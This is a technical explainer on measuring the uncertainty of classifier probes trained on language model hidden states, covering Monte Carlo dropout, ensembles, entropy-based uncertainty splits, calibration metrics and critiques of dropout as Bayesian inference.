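# Monte Carlo Dropout, Ensembles and Voting for Probes on Neural Network Hidden States

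## What is a probe, and what does it mean for one to be uncertain?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to find out what information it carries. The larger network is usually a language model, a system that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A probe might estimate whether a statement the model has just read is true, or whether an answer it has just written is correct. Some of these estimates are wrong, and researchers have two common ways to find out which ones to doubt. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run a single probe many times on the same input with random parts of the probe switched off. In an ensemble, they run several separately trained probes on the same input. Both methods produce several probabilities instead of one. What researchers can learn from these probabilities depends on which kind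 of uncertainty they want to measure and what they count as an improvement.

### From hidden state to probability

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector called the hidden state h, which has 4,096 coordinates in some models with about seven billion parameters. To build a probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, record h for each, and fit a classifier to predict the labels from the recorded vectors. The model's parameters stay fixed.

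Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for seeing what each layer of a network contributes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The raw score w·h + b is the logit. For a toy hidden state h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), with weights w = (1.5, −0.5, −1.0) and b = −0.3, the logit is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the probe gives the statement a 73% chance of being true. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold between "true" and "false".

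A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe passes h through one or more hidden layers of its own before the final sum, so it can pick up patterns that no single weighted sum captures. The extra flexibility often helps little. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained linear and MLP probes to predict whether a model's answers to factual questions were correct, and the MLP probe was not consistently better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with only 600 training examples per subject area, MLP probes gave markedly less trustworthy probabilities than linear ones.

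The best-known early probe for truth was an MLP. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, from cities ("Oranjestad is a city in Aruba") to chemical elements. They fed the statements to two language models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, and trained a probe with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on the hidden states. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. At the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where guessing would give about 50%. These averages are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen using the same test scores. Accuracy also varied widely by topic. With LLAMA2-7b, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. The same classifier trained on the output of BERT, an older text encoder, reached only 54%, which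 suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which statements were true.

The later paper *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such probes, when trained on a single task, generalise unevenly across layers and instructions, and get worse as the task demands more computation.

### Three things that a probability of 0.5 can mean

A probe may return 0.5 for a statement because the statement has no clear label. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, including "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day." All three human judges marked this sentence false, though Azaria and Mitchell concede that it is true in winter. Uncertainty that comes from the label itself, and that more training data would not remove, is called aleatoric.

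A probe can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few relevant examples. Azaria and Mitchell fitted their probe's roughly 1.09 million adjustable numbers to about 5,000 statements at a time. Many different settings of those numbers can fit such a training set about equally well and still give different answers for a new statement. More data would narrow the range of settings that fit. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, is called epistemic.

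*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses an olive to illustrate the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. About 60% of people say an olive is a fruit. They know what an olive is, but the category is fuzzy. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" may also be only 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, because they have seen too few examples. The paper's probe for frozen image models returns a distribution over possible classifiers and reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It gave "fruit" a probability of 57% with a high knowledge score (2.3 on the paper's scale), and "blicket" a probability of 91% with a low one (0.49). Without the knowledge score, the 91% would have looked like confidence.

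The language model's own uncertainty is distinct from the probe's, though people easily confuse the two. A model may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or its training data may not have covered the subject. A truth probe need not detect either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a binary probe has to classify statements about things absent from the model's training data as true or false, and sometimes does so with high confidence. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for example, gave the true statement "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a probability of 0.047. "Basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player, and the model seems not to have learned it.

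When a probe predicts whether the model's own answer is correct, a score of 0.5 can be a well-informed estimate that the model gets questions like this one right half the time. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes of this kind in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, as Xi and colleagues did later. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mainly separated questions the model could answer from questions it could not, but it failed on consistent mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer however they shuffled the options, accuracy was 4% and the probe's average score was 0.67.

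Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on which model is uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of methods for whole networks, stresses that the distinction is a modelling convention that shifts with the model class and the available features. A probe's only feature is the hidden state h. If the language model never learned whether a town is in Niger or Morocco, training the probe on more labelled statements will not add that fact to h. The probe's uncertainty is then aleatoric, even though training the language model on more text could have removed it.

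### Splitting the uncertainty of several predictions

Given several predictions for one input, whether from dropout passes or from ensemble members, the standard way to separate the two kinds uses entropy. For a yes/no question the entropy of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, zero at 0 and at 1, and about 0.29 bits at 0.05 or 0.95. With M predictions p₁ to p_M, the split is as follows:

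- total uncertainty = H(mean of the p's)
- aleatoric part = mean of the H(p)'s
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The difference in the last line is the mutual information between the label and the choice of classifier. It measures how much, on average, you would learn about the label by finding out which of the M classifiers is the right one. It is zero when all M agree exactly.

| Five predictions | Mean | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
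|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same mean, so the mean alone cannot distinguish them. In the second row, four predictions have an entropy of 0.286 bits and one has an entropy of 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is (4 × 0.286 + 1) / 5 = 0.43 bits and the remaining 0.57 bits are disagreement. In the bottom row, if the statement is true, all five predictions are badly wrong, but the epistemic part is still zero. The formula measures disagreement among the predictions supplied, which can stand for missing knowledge only if the procedure that produced them makes them disagree where knowledge is missing.

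*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) shows that the split behaves oddly even with ideal predictions. The mutual information, which is the epistemic part, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the predictions are exactly 0 and half exactly 1, a state in which one already knows that the label is not fuzzy at all. It is only about 0.28 bits under complete ignorance, where one would expect it to be largest and which statisticians usually picture as every probability from 0 to 1 being equally plausible. Wimmer and colleagues also object that the aleatoric figure is an average over the classifier's current beliefs, so when those beliefs are poor, the figure is off by an unknown amount. This matters in practice, since *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that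 existing estimators perform almost at random once labels are truly ambiguous. The two numbers are best read as descriptions of the predictions, since they may not measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after.

### Right order, wrong numbers

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a probe is from being calibrated. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by probability, take the absolute difference in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of positives, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC depends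 only on how the probe ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Two imaginary probes score ten statements, five true and five false. Probe A gives every true statement 0.95 and every false one 0.75. Probe B gives every statement 0.5.

| | Accuracy at a cut of 0.5 | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
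|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Probe B | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Probe A ranks every true statement above every false one, and with a threshold of 0.85 it would make no mistakes. But it gives every false statement a 75% chance of being true, which accounts for most of its ECE. The gap between predicted probability and actual frequency is 0.05 for half the cases and 0.75 for the other half. Probe B has learned nothing, yet it has the better ECE and Brier score. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a predictor can score well on these measures by repeating the average success rate for every case, and therefore reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

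Some real probes behave like Probe A. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the best of Azaria and Mitchell's probes had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 0.88, which they chose using a separate 30% of the sentences, increased accuracy to 71%. In a more extreme case, Xi and colleagues applied a linear probe trained on trivia questions to mathematics problems. The model had answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly and 94% of the mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the probe had a good AUROC of 0.864 but an ECE of 0.398.

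Two signals can also rank examples equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) compared a probe on a forecasting model with the confidence the model stated in words. The two AUROCs were nearly equal (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

Fitting a simple curve to held-out cases can often repair a probe's calibration, and it leaves AUROC unchanged if the curve preserves the order of the scores. Which probe scores better after the repair can still depend on the metric. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the repaired MLP probe had the lower ECE (0.039 against 0.072 for the linear probe), but the linear probe had the lower Brier score (0.184 against 0.196). The two metrics can rank probes differently because the Brier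 score also rewards distinguishing positive from negative cases, which ECE ignores, and because ECE depends on the choice of bins.

### What "more reliable" can mean

A claim that dropout or an ensemble makes a probe more reliable may mean that the probe is more accurate, that it is better calibrated, or that its uncertainty better indicates which classifications are wrong, so that a user knows which ones to check. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. For example, recalibration that moves no probability across the 0.5 threshold changes no classifications, so it cannot improve accuracy.

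A probe's uncertainty is useful when it helps identify the probe's errors. Suppose two probes each judge 80 of 100 statements correctly, and a user sends each probe's 20 most uncertain verdicts to a human. If 15 of the first probe's 20 errors are among them, 75 of the remaining 80 verdicts are right, or 94%. If the second probe's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, the human will see about four of those errors, and the remaining verdicts will still be only about 80% right. Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty identifies errors, treating the probe's mistakes as the positive cases and its uncertainty as the score. This differs from the AUROC for telling true statements from false ones, and a probe can do well on one and badly on the other.

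A single ordinary probe's probability already gives this sort of warning, with no extra computation, when it is close to 0.5. Using several passes or several probes requires more computation, so it is worthwhile only if it gives a better warning.

In the limitations section of their paper, Azaria and Mitchell suggested accepting a statement as true only if all, or nearly all, of several classifiers output "true", or using dropout layers for the same purpose. They also suggested marking doubtful statements so that the user could treat them with caution. They reported no test of either method. Such a strict rule could well lower accuracy, because it would withhold some correct "true" verdicts, but its warnings could still make it worth having.

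## How is Monte Carlo dropout applied to a probe?

Azaria and Mitchell proposed using dropout layers, which were designed to prevent overfitting during training. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace dropout to 2012, when Hinton and colleagues left out each unit of a network with probability 0.5 at every training step and used all the units for testing. In a common variant, a random mask sets each unit to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1 − p) so that the expected total does not change. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps drawing random masks after training.

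### The procedure

1. Train the probe with dropout at rate p.
2. Run the language model once on the new input, with no dropout inside it, and store the hidden state h.
3. Draw a fresh mask, apply it in the probe, and compute a logit z and a probability σ(z).
4. Repeat step 3 until there are T probabilities.
5. Record their mean and their spread.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns a whole network with a yes/no output, writes the last step as

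mean = (1/T) Σ σ(z_t), variance = (1/T) Σ (σ(z_t) − mean)²

The toy probe from the previous section has only three coordinates, so all eight possible masks can be listed. The coordinates contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −0.5 to the logit, plus a constant of −0.3. At p = 0.5, the masks are equally likely and the surviving contributions double.

| Contributions that survive | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
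| none | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 and 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 and −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 and −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| all three | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| **Average** | **1.0** | **0.67** |

With dropout off, the probe gives a logit of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73. The eight passes with dropout on have the same average logit but a lower average probability. Their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, and three of them are below 0.5.

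Researchers use the passes in different ways. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), which used a fine-tuned image classifier, took the prediction from the deterministic pass and used 30 dropout passes only to measure the spread. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, tried both the average of the probabilities across passes and the entropy of the counts of how often each class was predicted.

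The choice between measuring spread in logits and in probabilities also matters. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.83, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.17 around a mean logit of 0.5, but under 0.01 around a mean logit of 5, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Sorting cases by the spread of their probabilities therefore largely sorts them by how close their probability is to 0.5, which the user already knew from the deterministic pass.

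### How many passes, at what rate, and where

More passes reduce the sampling noise in the estimate. If the logits are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16% with 20 passes, 10% with 50 and 5% with 200. The published choices fall in that range, though nearly all are for whole networks. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes on binary classifiers and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. In Holm and colleagues' test on news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) was 0.821 with one noisy pass, 0.862 with 10, 0.859 with 50 and 0.857 with 1,000. They chose 50, though these scores suggest 10 would have been enough for the classifications themselves.

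The extra passes add very little computation because the language model runs only once and only the probe runs again. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a linear probe takes one dot product and under half a millisecond, so the language model's pass takes most of the time. Fifty passes of a linear probe over 4,096 coordinates take about 205,000 multiplications, while a language model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion for a single token. Even 50 passes of Azaria and Mitchell's larger probe, which has 1.09 million weights, would add less than 1% to that.

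Holm and colleagues saved computation in the same way in text classifiers, storing an intermediate representation and rerunning only the last part of the network. They still found that a single ordinary pass was about ten times faster than MC dropout and gave competitive uncertainty estimates. The difference in speed matters much less when a large language model has to run first anyway.

The dropout rate is harder to choose and depends partly on where the mask acts. Labach and colleagues give the original recommendation as 0.2 for a network's inputs and 0.5 for its hidden layers. A linear probe has no hidden layer, so the mask can only act on the coordinates of h. With an MLP probe, the user can mask h, the probe's hidden units, or both. Masking only the hidden units takes slightly less computation, because the first layer's sums can be computed once and reused. It also leaves most of the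 probe's weights fixed, which matters for the theory behind the method.

### Gal and Ghahramani's argument

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to treat the spread of the passes as more than arbitrary noise. It shows that dropout training approximately fits a distribution over a network's weights, and that each test-time pass uses weights sampled from that distribution. The original argument uses Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a more direct version for classifiers. Both papers concern whole networks, but the argument applies to any network with dropout before its weights, including a probe.

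A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights W, before seeing any labels, and combines it with the training data to get the posterior, which gives the probability of each weight setting given that data. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the predictions from all weight settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as its form allows.

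Gal and Ghahramani chose a distribution q that reproduces dropout. A sample from q is a weight matrix M with each column multiplied by a random variable that is either 0 or 1. Zeroing a column has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds it, so sampling from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask. Only M is learned, since the user fixes the dropout rate in advance.

The following inequality holds for any q:

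log Pr(labels) ≥ E_q[log Pr(labels | W)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side is the log of the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels under the model as a whole. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence of q from the posterior, so adjusting M to raise the right side moves q closer to the posterior.

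Each term on the right corresponds to something in ordinary dropout training. The first is the expected log-probability of the labels when W comes from q. Drawing one mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and this estimate is the usual dropout loss with its sign reversed. The second term reduces, after an approximation, to a penalty on the squared entries of M. Engineers call such a penalty weight decay and often add it anyway. For a classifier with N training examples, Gal and Ghahramani's formula implies a weight decay of

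λ = (1 − p) l² / (2N)

where l sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero. A user who collects ten times as much data and leaves λ alone has therefore tightened the prior without meaning to.

For a new input, Monte Carlo dropout replaces the Bayesian average over the posterior with an average over q, which it approximates with T dropout passes, each using one random draw from q. The mean of the T predicted probabilities is the approximate predictive distribution, and their spread reflects the uncertainty about W.

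One of Gal and Ghahramani's demonstrations is fairly similar to a probe. They trained a network on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5, applied only before the last layer, and gave it 12 images of a "1" at increasing rotations. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 passes, the scores for the competing digits overlapped in the middle images, where a single pass could still return a high probability for "5". However, they trained the last layer together with the layers below it, whereas a probe's hidden states come from a frozen model.

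The derivation assumes training with dropout, so it does not cover a probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression and masked only afterwards. It also treats only the weights that a mask can reach as uncertain. In Azaria and Mitchell's architecture, the first layer holds 96% of the weights, and the theory treats these as known exactly if dropout acts only on the hidden units. Even when every condition holds, researchers dispute whether q resembles the true posterior closely enough for the spread to count as Bayesian uncertainty.

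Earlier, Maeda (2014) derived a similar bound in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, treating the masks as the unknown quantity and the weights as settings to tune. In that version, the dropout rate can be learned from the data by raising the bound, instead of being chosen by the user.

*Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) proves, without assuming a prior, that the dropout training loss is never lower than the loss of the averaged prediction. If two masks give a true statement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their log losses average 0.40, while the log loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36. Averaging therefore does better than a typical noisy pass, but the theorem doesn't compare it with the deterministic pass, which is the real alternative.

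### A linear probe needs no sampling

With a linear probe, the mean and variance of the logit follow from a short calculation. Let m_i be 1 if coordinate i survives, with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. The noisy logit is

z = b + Σ m_i w_i h_i / (1 − p)

Since m_i has mean 1 − p, the scaling cancels and the mean of z is w·h + b, the deterministic logit. The variance of m_i is p(1 − p). Dividing by (1 − p)² leaves p/(1 − p), and because the masks are independent, the variances add:

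variance of z = [p / (1 − p)] Σ (w_i h_i)²

In the toy example the sum is 1.44 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 2.05. At p = 0.5 the factor in front of the sum is 1, so the standard deviation is √2.05 ≈ 1.43, which matches the table of eight masks. For a linear probe, one line of code computes this standard deviation exactly, while running T passes estimates it with sampling error.

When many coordinates contribute and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes z nearly Gaussian. Wang and Manning's "fast dropout" (2013) is based on this approximation. *Deep Active Learning with Adaptive Acquisition* (2019) applies fast dropout to every layer of a network by matching means and variances, but a linear probe has only one layer.

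Suppose a probe has a deterministic logit of 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62, and Σ(w_i h_i)² = 6.25. The sum would have this value if 2,500 coordinates each contributed either +0.05 or −0.05 to the logit.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the logit | Range of the middle 95% of probabilities | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.12 to 0.95 | 0.59 |
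| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.57 |

Every row uses the same weights, hidden state and training data. The probe looks moderately uncertain at a dropout rate of 0.1 and completely uncertain at 0.5 only because the user chose a different rate, so the size of the logit spread is arbitrary. The ranking of inputs by logit spread stays the same, because with fixed weights, changing the rate multiplies every input's standard deviation by the same factor.

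Retraining at each dropout rate complicates this, because the weights adapt to the noise. In Gal and Ghahramani's regression networks, uncertainty differed between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 early in training but was almost indistinguishable by the end. *Recoding latent sentence representations* (2021) trained recurrent language models at several rates and found higher uncertainty at lower rates, the reverse of the trend in the table. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which used dropout inside a language model, epistemic uncertainty rose with the rate. All three results are for whole networks, and none provides a rule for choosing a probe's dropout rate.

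The choice of coordinates also matters, and it is easier to overlook. *Grounding Probes* rescales the hidden state, projects it onto its leading components, fits a logistic regression there, and then folds these steps into a single weighted sum of the raw coordinates. The folded and unfolded probes give identical probabilities, but under dropout they would not, because Σ(w_i h_i)² depends on which coordinates the mask acts on. For example, a raw coordinate that always sits near 10 and has a weight of 0.5 adds about 25 to the sum. If the user first subtracts its average and moves the constant into b, it adds almost nothing. Dropping a raw coordinate replaces it with zero, a value it may never take, while dropping a centred one replaces it with its training average. Centring therefore seems more sensible, though it changes the spread without changing the deterministic verdict.

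The last column of the table shows the same pull towards 0.5 as the toy example. Above a logit of zero, the sigmoid flattens, so lowering the logit reduces the probability more than raising it by the same amount increases it. Below zero, the reverse is true. If the noise is symmetric, as it nearly is with many coordinates, the average never crosses 0.5, so averaging the probabilities doesn't change any classifications at that threshold. Averaging can still improve the calibration of an overconfident probe or worsen that of an underconfident one.

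The linear case probably covers a good deal of practice. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

### What dropout does while the probe is training

Dropout also changes the weights that a probe learns. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked this out for logistic regression, which is what a linear probe is. The expected dropout loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. Expanding the penalty to second order, and writing P_n for the probe's probability on training example n, gives

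penalty ≈ ½ Σ_n P_n(1 − P_n) × [p / (1 − p)] Σ_i (w_i h_ni)²

The part after the multiplication sign is the dropout variance of the logit for example n. Training with dropout therefore penalizes the same variance that MC dropout later measures, and penalizes it most when P_n is near 0.5.

The penalty is a form of L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, but it penalises a weight more when its coordinate takes larger values and when the probe's predictions are less certain while that coordinate is active. A feature that is usually zero can therefore have a large weight with little penalty. Wager and colleagues simulated this case with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On test examples with an active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with plain L2. Over all test examples, it was 55% with dropout and 53% with plain L2.

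This advantage applies to word counts in documents, where most entries are zero. The coordinates of a hidden state are rarely zero, and once a user standardises them to the same average size, the dropout penalty should behave much like plain L2. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes for hallucination (fluent but false output) on three models of about seven billion parameters. An L2-regularised logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Plain L2 is already hard to beat, so there is little reason to train a linear probe with dropout to improve its accuracy.

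Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, objects to the derivation. The second-order formula is the first few terms of an infinite series, and for logistic regression the series converges only if the noise moves the logit by less than 2π. Dropout sets no such limit, so Schluter calls the equivalence with L2 ill-founded. The true limit is tighter. It is π at a logit of zero, because log(1 + e^z) has a singularity at z = πi. In the worked example, about one pass in five moves the logit past the limit at p = 0.5, and almost none do at p = 0.1.

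However, the first terms of a divergent series can still be useful. Wager and colleagues compared the approximate penalty with the exact one and found it generally accurate, though too high for predicted probabilities near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. Consistent with this, the approximate penalty for the single input in the worked example is 0.082 at a dropout rate of p = 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.077. At p = 0.5, the values are 0.73 and 0.52. *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (2023) uses the same expansion and cites their comparison. Schluter's objection means the formula does not hold in general, but it is still a good approximation at low dropout rates. The objection does not apply to the closed-form variance of the logit, which involves no expansion.

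### Dropout on actual probes

Few studies test Monte Carlo dropout directly on probes. *ICR Probe* (2025) trained an MLP to detect hallucinations with dropout at a rate of 0.3 after each hidden layer, but it used dropout as a regulariser, and the MLP's input was a set of scores derived from the hidden states rather than the states themselves. *A deep learning pipeline for PAM50 subtype classification using histopathology images* (2026), a medical imaging study, came closer to the full procedure. It froze an image network, took its 512-dimensional output for each patch of tissue, and ran a classification head on that output 20 times at a dropout rate of 0.5. It then used the variance across the passes to filter out uncertain patches.

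*Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, is a student project from a Stanford course on probes for a language model. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a truth probe without labels. For each question, it takes the hidden states of a version answered "yes" and a version answered "no". A consistency term in the loss pushes the probe's probabilities for the two versions to add up to 1. A confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards 0, which keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything but also encourages extreme probabilities, and these are bad for calibration.

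The students proposed a "dropout loss" as a remedy. During training, they ran several dropout passes on each example and added the variance of the resulting probabilities to the loss. They tested this on hidden states from DeBERTa, a text encoder, using film reviews (IMDB) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ).

| Probe | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
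| Original CCS | 86.1% | 0.107 | 65.8% | 0.259 |
| CCS with ordinary dropout | 86.1% | 0.103 | 65.7% | 0.243 |
| CCS with dropout loss added | 85.4% | 0.113 | 65.4% | 0.258 |
| Ordinary dropout, no confidence term | 87.4% | 0.093 | 65.4% | 0.247 |
| Dropout loss, no confidence term | 87.5% | 0.095 | 65.7% | 0.260 |
| Logistic regression trained on labels | 93.0% | 0.055 | 80.5% | 0.139 |

In Tao and colleagues' results on IMDB, adding the dropout loss to the original CCS made accuracy and calibration slightly worse. Both improved only when they also removed the confidence term, and ordinary dropout without that term did about as well. They credit the dropout loss with the improvement, but ordinary dropout may have a similar effect. In the linear case, it already penalises P(1 − P) times the dropout variance of the logit, and the variance of the probabilities is approximately [P(1 − P)]² times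 that same variance.

The differences are also small and come from one text encoder, without error bars. The students had no time for a full search over training settings. They used the variance only during training and never checked whether high variance at test time indicates a wrong verdict.

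## Is the spread of dropout runs a Bayesian uncertainty?

Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training moves a distribution q over the weights closer to the Bayesian posterior, but q may still end up far from the posterior because it can only take the forms that dropout masks allow. Critics have compared q with exact or near-exact posteriors in small models and found several mismatches. None of their experiments used probes on frozen hidden states, but several of their examples are linear models, so the results carry over fairly directly to a linear probe.

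### More data, same spread

Ian Osband, whose 2016 workshop paper had "the dangers of dropout" in its title, objects that, unlike a posterior, dropout's spread does not narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a simple version of this for any network in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Repeating every training example a thousand times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training loss is an average over examples and copying them all equally does not change the average. They admit that this case is somewhat contrived.

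Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the result assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay. But keeping the prior fixed requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. A one-feature model shows whether lowering weight decay this way helps.

Suppose a feature x is always +1 or −1, and y equals wx plus noise with variance 1. The true weight w is 1, and the prior on w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After n examples, the exact posterior variance of w is 1/(n + 1).

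Under dropout at rate p, w is 0 with probability p and otherwise equals a fitted value m, which already includes the usual rescaling. The variance of w is p(1 − p)m². *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, derives the best m for Bayesian linear regression. In this example, the best m is n/(n + 1) if the noise averages out.

| Examples (n) | Exact variance | Dropout variance, p = 0.1 | Dropout variance, learned p |
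|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.088 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.090 | practically 0 |

At a fixed rate of 0.1, the dropout variance is by coincidence about right for 10 examples, but it is 90 times too large for 1,000. It even rises slightly with more examples, because m gets closer to 1 as the data outweigh the prior.

The error in the spread differs from input to input, so the spread can rank one probe's verdicts wrongly. If it were 90 times too large for every input, the ranking would still be correct. Suppose the same model has a second feature, also with a true weight of 1, which is active in only 10 training examples, while the first is active in 1,000 others. An input that depends on the second feature should have about 91 times the variance of one that depends on the first. Dropout gives a variance of 0.074 for the second and 0.090 for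 the first, so the verdict on the less familiar input looks slightly more certain.

### Learning the dropout rate

The usual reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. *Deep Insights* proves that, in linear regression, the rate that optimises the variational objective falls to zero as the data grow without limit, so q does shrink to a single point. For the one-feature model, the objective (with constants left out) is to minimise

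p n²/(n + 1) − 2H(p)

where H is the entropy of the mask, in natural units. The first term is the cost of sometimes predicting with a weight of zero, and it grows with n. The second term favours random masks and does not grow. The minimum is at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(n² / (2(n + 1))))

This gives the last column of the table. With 10 examples, the learned rate is about 0.01 and the variance is a tenth of the exact value. With 100, almost no spread is left, although the exact posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dropout can only replace the fitted weight with zero. The data rule out zero exponentially fast, but they narrow the range of plausible weights near 1 much more slowly. By the same algebra, the variance at the learned rate in this model is at most 45% of the exact variance, whatever the data, so tuning the rate overcorrects a spread that was far too wide and leaves it too narrow.

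Osband and colleagues anticipated something like this. They accept that tuning improves the approximation in the limit, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it is from exact inference.

The learned rate falls more slowly in larger networks as data is added. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replaced each 0-or-1 mask entry with a number usually close to 0 or 1, so that gradient descent could adjust the rate along with the weights. They fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to a noisy straight line. The learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. The entropy term grows with the number of units that dropout can remove, so a network with thousands of them needs more data to bring the rate down.

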